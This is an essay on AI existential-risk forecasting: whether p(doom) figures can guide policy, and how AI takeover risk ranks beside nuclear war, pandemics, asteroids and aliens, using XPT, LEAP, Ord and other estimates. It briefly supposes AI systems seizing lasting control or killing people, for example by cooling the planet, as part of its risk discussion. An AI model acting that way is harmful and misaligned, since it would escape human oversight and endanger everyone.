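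The third way to justify an estimate is to point to the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is excellent at calling elections and then announces, with no evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe her, because skill at one kind of question needn't carry over to another. They also read XPT participants' explanations and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone.

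This matters to them because governments have to justify their actions to the people those actions burden. If a government stops companies from releasing AI models openly, it should be able to give reasons that don't depend on a belief reasonable people can reject. They also worry about how people use the numbers, because a 1% chance of billions of deaths is such a large expected loss that it seems to justify almost anything, including a halt to AI development. They would reject such restrictions and prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

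Narayanan and Kapoor are happy for governments to use forecasts of AI milestones, which forecasters can learn from, but warn that the milestones need careful definitions. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams, which they think is a poor guide to what AI will do to the world.

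Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against precise estimates is mostly persuasive, because the surveys, tournaments and base rates can't justify choosing 3% over 1% or 10%. They also said that if we trust any of the XPT's estimates, we should trust the superforecasters', because domain experts had done worse in earlier research. That argument is weaker now, because the two groups were about equally accurate in the XPT itself, and the experts did better on AI.

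### Deciding without a reliable number

The main reply is that governments have to act under uncertainty anyway. Spending nothing on AI safety is also a choice, and it makes sense only if the risk is small or the spending wouldn't help. A government that doesn't put a number on the risk still has to make that judgement, but the judgement is harder for others to see and criticise.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay is an example. They mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because her p(doom) was only 15%. They say this is about a thousand times higher than they would be comfortable calling optimistic, which implies about 0.015%. They also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate, since the uncertainty should apply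 to both sides.

They would answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That principle is reasonable for most laws, but it is less convincing when an activity might endanger people who never agreed to it, because allowing the activity also imposes a risk on them.

Using words instead of numbers brings back the problem Kennedy had with "a fair chance". Mellers and colleagues cite research in which people gave numerical meanings to phrases such as "distinct possibility". The middle half of the answers for "possible" covered as much as 43 percentage points. "Negligible", the word Narayanan and Kapoor use for a low risk, could mean one in a hundred to one reader and one in a million to another.

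Numbers also make it easier to notice when people change their minds. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine before 2023. They raised that to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, while some news outlets were still saying that it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. These forecasters also had no close precedent to give them a base rate. But they could watch troop movements and got their answer within weeks, so this example gives only limited support to forecasts about 2100.

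A doctoral researcher whom the AI critic Gary Marcus quotes in his newsletter suggests instead that we first work out how high the risk would have to be to justify a particular measure, and then ask whether it is that high. On this view, p(doom) matters only because people who think the risk is higher will accept larger sacrifices to reduce it.

Suppose a measure costs C, a catastrophe would cost D, and the measure would remove a fraction f of the risk. It is worth the money if the risk p is above

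p = C / (f × D)

Take a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion and a measure that would remove a tenth of the risk. If the measure costs $10 billion, it is worthwhile at any risk above 0.1%. At $1 trillion, the risk would have to be above 10%. Going by their medians for an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100 (2.13% and 12%), the XPT's superforecasters and experts should both support the first measure, but only the experts should support the second. (This leaves out the time value of money and any value placed on future generations.)

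The threshold can be as uncertain as the risk, because it depends on a guess about how much the measure would help. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report on forecasts of when AGI will arrive, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given action would change that chance. They recommend asking for conditional forecasts, such as how AI would develop under different policies.

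A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a related problem. We can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike assuming nobody tries to deflect it, then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a product people will buy. One person who says 10% may be assuming that safety work carries on as now, while another may be assuming that it improves. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here. That goes too far, because forecasters can state their assumptions about safety work along with their estimates.

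Sarma and colleagues also recommend that governments treat forecasts of AGI as a source of scenarios to prepare for. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The report suggests deciding in advance which developments should prompt a rethink, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks without help, or doing more than half of AI research.

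The former US homeland security official Juliette Kayyem takes a similar approach to disasters in general. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, she measures success by how much harm officials avoid once something has gone wrong, for example if 4,000 people die instead of 100,000. That works for a cyberattack or an engineered disease, where a good emergency plan is valuable whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%. It helps much less with a takeover, because people who have permanently lost control can't limit the damage. Most of the effort would have to come beforehand, and governments would still need some idea of how likely a takeover is to decide how much to spend.

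## How does AI takeover rank beside asteroids, aliens, nuclear war and pandemics?

How much a government should spend on preventing an AI takeover also depends on what other dangers it needs to spend money on. People often rank these dangers by comparing a survey of AI researchers with a count of craters or a bookmaker's odds, so the ranking depends as much on the methods as on the dangers. A fairer comparison uses estimates from people who rated several dangers in the same way. The superforecasters in the XPT did this in 2022, and most of the figures below are their medians, taken from Hadshar.

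| Risk | Over 10% of people die | Extinction | Period | Whose estimate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | To 2100 | XPT superforecasters | Judgement |
| AI | 12% | 3% | To 2100 | XPT AI experts | Judgement |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | To 2100 | XPT superforecasters | Judgement, some history, climate models |
| Engineered diseases | 0.8% | 0.01% | To 2100 | XPT superforecasters | Judgement |
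| Natural diseases | 1% | 0.0018% | To 2100 | XPT superforecasters | Judgement, past epidemics |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | To 2100 | XPT superforecasters | Judgement, geological record |
| Asteroids | 0.0008% (any strike over 1 km) | Under 0.0001% | A century | Astronomers | Telescope counts and orbits |
| Aliens | – | Under 0.000007% (lasting takeover) | A century | Limit from the Earth's history | No known takeover so far |

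The tournament had no separate questions on asteroids or aliens, so those two rows come from physical evidence. The first asteroid figure, 1 in 120,000 for the coming century, is an estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites. It is close to the 1 in 90,000 that follows from NASA's counts. Whether such a strike would kill a tenth of humanity is disputed.

Neither outcome column measures AI takeover. A takeover could leave everyone alive, and it has no real counterpart for an asteroid or an epidemic.

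### Mass death and extinction give different rankings

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. They thought a catastrophe on that scale was more likely to kill everyone if AI caused it. Dividing the median forecast for extinction by the median forecast for a catastrophe puts that chance at about 18% for AI, 2% for nuclear war, 1% for engineered diseases and 0.2% for natural ones.

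The low figures for war and disease fit the research that ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews. He knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction, since the disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise almost all of them. No comparable research supports the 18% for AI, which depends on whether an AI would be able and willing to pursue the survivors.

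The ranking also changes with the period. For extinction by 2030, the superforecasters put nuclear war at 0.001%, natural causes other than disease at 0.0004% and AI last, at 0.0001%. For extinction by 2050, they put AI first, at 0.03%, and nuclear war at 0.01%.

For the same reason, only some of the figures can be extended to a full century. Natural disasters happen at a fairly steady rate, so 0.0043% over the 78 years to 2100 becomes about 0.0055% over a century, or 1 in 18,000. The forecasts of mass death from nuclear war also imply a fairly steady rate, between 0.04% and 0.07% a year in each part of the period, so about 5% a century is reasonable. The AI forecasts imply about 0.001% a year up to 2030 and then about 30 times that rate over the following 20 years, so they give no single yearly rate to extend to a century.

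The disease figures deserve less weight than the others because people answered those questions only once, without months of debate. The tournament's funders worried that the questions might spread dangerous information, so the institute asked them in a separate survey after the main tournament.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about all causes together, and the superforecasters' medians were 9% for mass death and 1% for extinction. Their medians for the separate causes add up to 8% for mass death but only 0.47% for extinction. Medians needn't add up, but some of the gap for extinction probably reflects dangers the institute didn't ask about separately. The median expert across all fields gave 20% for mass death and 6% for extinction.

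### Two earlier lists

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers to an informal questionnaire that participants filled in at an Oxford conference on global catastrophes in July 2008. Toby Ord gave his own estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. They are for existential catastrophe, which includes permanent collapse or dystopia as well as extinction.

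| | Oxford conference, 2008: extinction by 2100 | Ord, 2020: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters, 2022: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 10% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% | 0.074% |
| Natural pandemic | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | – | 0.01% | 0.0043% |
| All causes | 19% | 16.7% | 1% |

AI is the highest single entry in each column, but conference participants gave the same 5% to a danger that isn't in the table, weapons made with molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom). In 2020, Ord put nanotechnology in a group of "other" human-made risks, along with aliens, lasting dictatorship, microbes brought back from other planets and radical scientific experiments, and gave the whole group 2%. Opinion about a speculative danger can evidently change a lot within 12 years,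 even without a disaster to learn from.

Sandberg and Bostrom advise treating their results with caution. They excluded blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. Their conference survey's median estimates for AI were 5% for at least a billion deaths and 5% for extinction, compared with 10% and 1% for nuclear war. In both this survey and the XPT, people thought a disaster on that scale was much more likely to end in extinction if AI caused it than if nuclear war did.

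Ord and the superforecasters come closest on nuclear war, where his estimate is 1.4 times theirs, and on natural causes other than disease, where it is 2.3 times theirs. His estimate is 26 times as high as theirs for AI and 330 times as high for engineered pandemics. Ord's estimates cover a broader range of outcomes, which explains part of the gap on AI, because he would count a takeover without mass deaths and they would not. This explains less of the gap on engineered pandemics, which another team of researchers judged extremely unlikely to cause extinction, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh. Ord and the superforecasters rank the risks in the same order. Hadshar writes that they also agree on the ratios between the risks, but Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' is five times theirs.

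Ord warns that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, finds this surprisingly precise for such a subject. A commenter there suggests that Ord rounded most of his figures to the nearest power of ten. Rounding this way on a logarithmic scale can change a figure by a factor of up to √10, or about 3.2, so Ord may only mean that his estimates are correct to the nearest power of ten.

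Ord's ranking would hold even with much larger errors than that. His estimates would have to be ten times too high for AI and ten times too low for nuclear war before the two risks were equal. The superforecasters' ranking for extinction is less robust, since errors of 2.3 times in opposite directions would be enough.

Ord rates the risk from AI much higher than the risk from asteroids. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* cites his book's estimate that a supervolcano is 100 times as likely as asteroids and comets combined to cause a civilisation-threatening catastrophe in the next century. If existential risk divides up in the same way, Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for all natural causes includes about 1 in a million for asteroids and comets, and his estimate for AI is 100,000 times that.

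Ord has since reconsidered some of the dangers in *The Precipice Revisited*. He thinks the existential risk from climate change has fallen, because emissions are well below the worst path and scientists now consider extreme warming less likely. He thinks nuclear risk has risen, because of the war in Ukraine and a likely new arms race. On AI, he saw changes in both directions. Language models learn a great deal about human values from human writing, and they aren't agents unless somebody makes them into agents, but the world's largest companies had begun racing one another. The point about agents is less reassuring now that companies sell agents built from these models.

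### AI's share of the total

The LEAP survey of May and June 2026 asked about catastrophes caused by AI and catastrophes from any cause, again using a threshold of 10% of people dying. If AI progress is rapid up to 2030, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% from AI and 15% from any cause. The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent. The median expert's share was 67% if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

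With slow progress, the median for AI is 2%. If that is 30% of the total, the total is about 7%, which leaves 5% for everything else. With rapid progress, everything else also comes to 5%. Dividing medians gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests that the typical expert expects faster AI progress to raise the risk from AI and leave the other risks about the same.

Some panellists would reject that way of dividing things up. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without AI is hard to imagine. Others thought that the main non-AI dangers are independent of AI. The dispute affects every table of this kind. If a virus designed with AI kills a billion people, the deaths could count under AI, engineered diseases or both. A forecaster who counts them under AI will rank AI higher than one who doesn't, even if both expect the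 same events.

### LeCun's ranking

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and founder of AMI Labs, ranks AI much lower. According to Scribner, he thinks any figure for p(doom) is a wild guess, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". He had earlier rated AI less likely than an asteroid to cause extinction.

His ranking of AI doom below nuclear holocaust is close to the superforecasters' view, depending on what he means by the two terms. If doom means extinction and a nuclear holocaust means mass death, they agree with him, with median estimates of 0.38% for AI and 4% for nuclear war. If both mean mass death, they still put AI lower, but only by about half. If both mean extinction, they put AI higher.

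LeCun's asteroid comparison is a much stronger claim, because the chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity in a century is below 1 in a million. The chance for AI would have to be lower still. LEAP's experts and superforecasters give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Anyone who accepts that forecast and agrees with LeCun must think that AGI, if it arrives, has less than about a 1 in 800,000 chance of wiping out humanity.

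That could be right if AI never gains the means to kill everyone, or if several independent safeguards would all have to fail first. Six independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail one time in a million. But if they aren't independent, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the same flaw defeats all six, the risk is about 1,000 times the limit for asteroids.

The argument for safety could also contain a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Nick Bostrom's point that when a risk is very small, the chance of an error in the assessment often matters more than the assessment itself. They reply that any allowance for such an error has to be a guess, since a model can't be used to estimate the chance that it is wrong. They are right, but the guess has to be extremely small to keep the total risk below 1 in a million. Astronomers can defend a number that small for asteroid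 impacts because they have counted the asteroids.

LeCun isn't alone, though. David Thorstad and more than a tenth of the superforecasters also gave AI estimates below the limit for asteroids.

### Equal numbers that differ in kind

Suppose an asteroid and a new machine each have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the next decade. The asteroid estimate comes from a long record of impacts, while the machine estimate comes from an argument that you think has a 10% chance of being right. If the argument is right, the machine has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and if it is wrong, the machine is harmless.

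Another year of astronomy would leave the asteroid's estimated risk at about 1%, while a good experiment on the machine could change its estimated risk to 10% or zero. If nothing changes for ten decades, the asteroid's cumulative risk grows to 9.6%, but the machine's grows only to 6.5%, because the machine is probably harmless, in which case waiting longer adds no risk.

The two figures deserve equal weight in a decision that has to be made today, because the machine's 1% already allows for the chance that the argument is wrong. But the two risks call for different next steps. It is worth funding research into whether the machine is dangerous, and choosing precautions that are easy to tighten or drop. More research on how often asteroids hit would change little, so the money is better spent on finding the ones that threaten us and learning to deflect them.

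Estimates of the risk from real asteroids can change too. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a warning that upper limits on risk drawn from humanity's survival ignore how a natural disaster might interact with weak points in modern civilisation, such as supply chains. A new argument about aliens' motives would hardly change the limit on the risk from aliens, but that limit would mean little if astronomers found an alien probe in the solar system.

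An estimate of AI risk has more room to fall than to rise. Ord's 10% could fall a thousandfold but can rise at most tenfold, to 100%, and by the consistency rule that Carlsmith discusses, he should give that rise no more than a 10% chance. The superforecasters' 0.38% could move a long way in either direction. The middle half of the XPT's AI experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%, a fair indication of how much a change of assumptions can alter someone's estimate.

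However, forecasters rarely change these figures much, even after months of debate. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that they keep their initial opinions because there is so little evidence that could change them. So an AI figure can stay the same for years and still have weak support.

Uncertainty of this kind can also distort a ranking. titotal (2026) explains how in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, using a statistical effect called the *optimizer's curse*. Suppose a researcher estimates one danger at 1.1% when its true risk is 1%, and another, which is harder to assess, at 2% when its true risk is 0.25%. She ranks the smaller danger first. When people rank many dangers, they tend to have overestimated the ones at the top, and the largest overestimates occur where the evidence is thinnest. On this argument, a ranking is likely to place AI and alien invasion too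 high and nuclear war and asteroids too low.

To see how large the effect could be, titotal simulated a researcher who assesses 100 dangers and is typically wrong by a factor of up to 100 in either direction. In the median run, the estimate for the top-ranked danger was about 60,000 times too high.

The effect is real, but its size in the simulation comes largely from the starting assumptions. Only 1 in 100,000 of the simulated dangers has a true risk above 1%, so almost any estimate above 1% must be too high. Anyone who thinks machines cleverer than people are not a typical danger on a list of 100 has no reason to accept that starting point. titotal chose it because many natural hazards follow a similar pattern, but admits that this is not a strong argument and stresses that the true figure could be far higher or lower. It is sensible to lower an AI estimate by more than a nuclear one, but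 we don't know by how much. In the superforecasters' extinction forecasts, lowering the AI estimate fivefold relative to the nuclear one would be enough to put nuclear war first.

### Why people who rated AI low still wanted to spend more on it

Besides the question about an extra $10,000, the XPT asked participants how they would divide the time of 100 new researchers, and how they would divide $50 billion if nobody were spending anything on these risks yet. Participants answered all three questions before and after the tournament. According to Hadshar, superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share every time, except that after the tournament the superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second for the $50 billion.

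The wording of the two questions may account for some of the switch. The $10,000 question was about existential risk, and the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, though small, was higher than their figure for any other danger on the list. The $50 billion question was about catastrophic risks, where they had ranked nuclear war first.

Another explanation, from Hadshar, is that the superforecasters thought AI was underfunded compared with other dangers. If each doubling of spending on a danger reduces it by the same fraction, the value of the next dollar is proportional to the size of the risk divided by current spending on it. For example, if nuclear war were twice as likely as an AI catastrophe but already got ten times the money, the next dollar would do five times as much good if spent on AI.

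Those amounts are invented, and the real ones change. Ord reports that the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, has left the field. That makes the next dollar for nuclear work more valuable, even for someone whose forecasts haven't changed.
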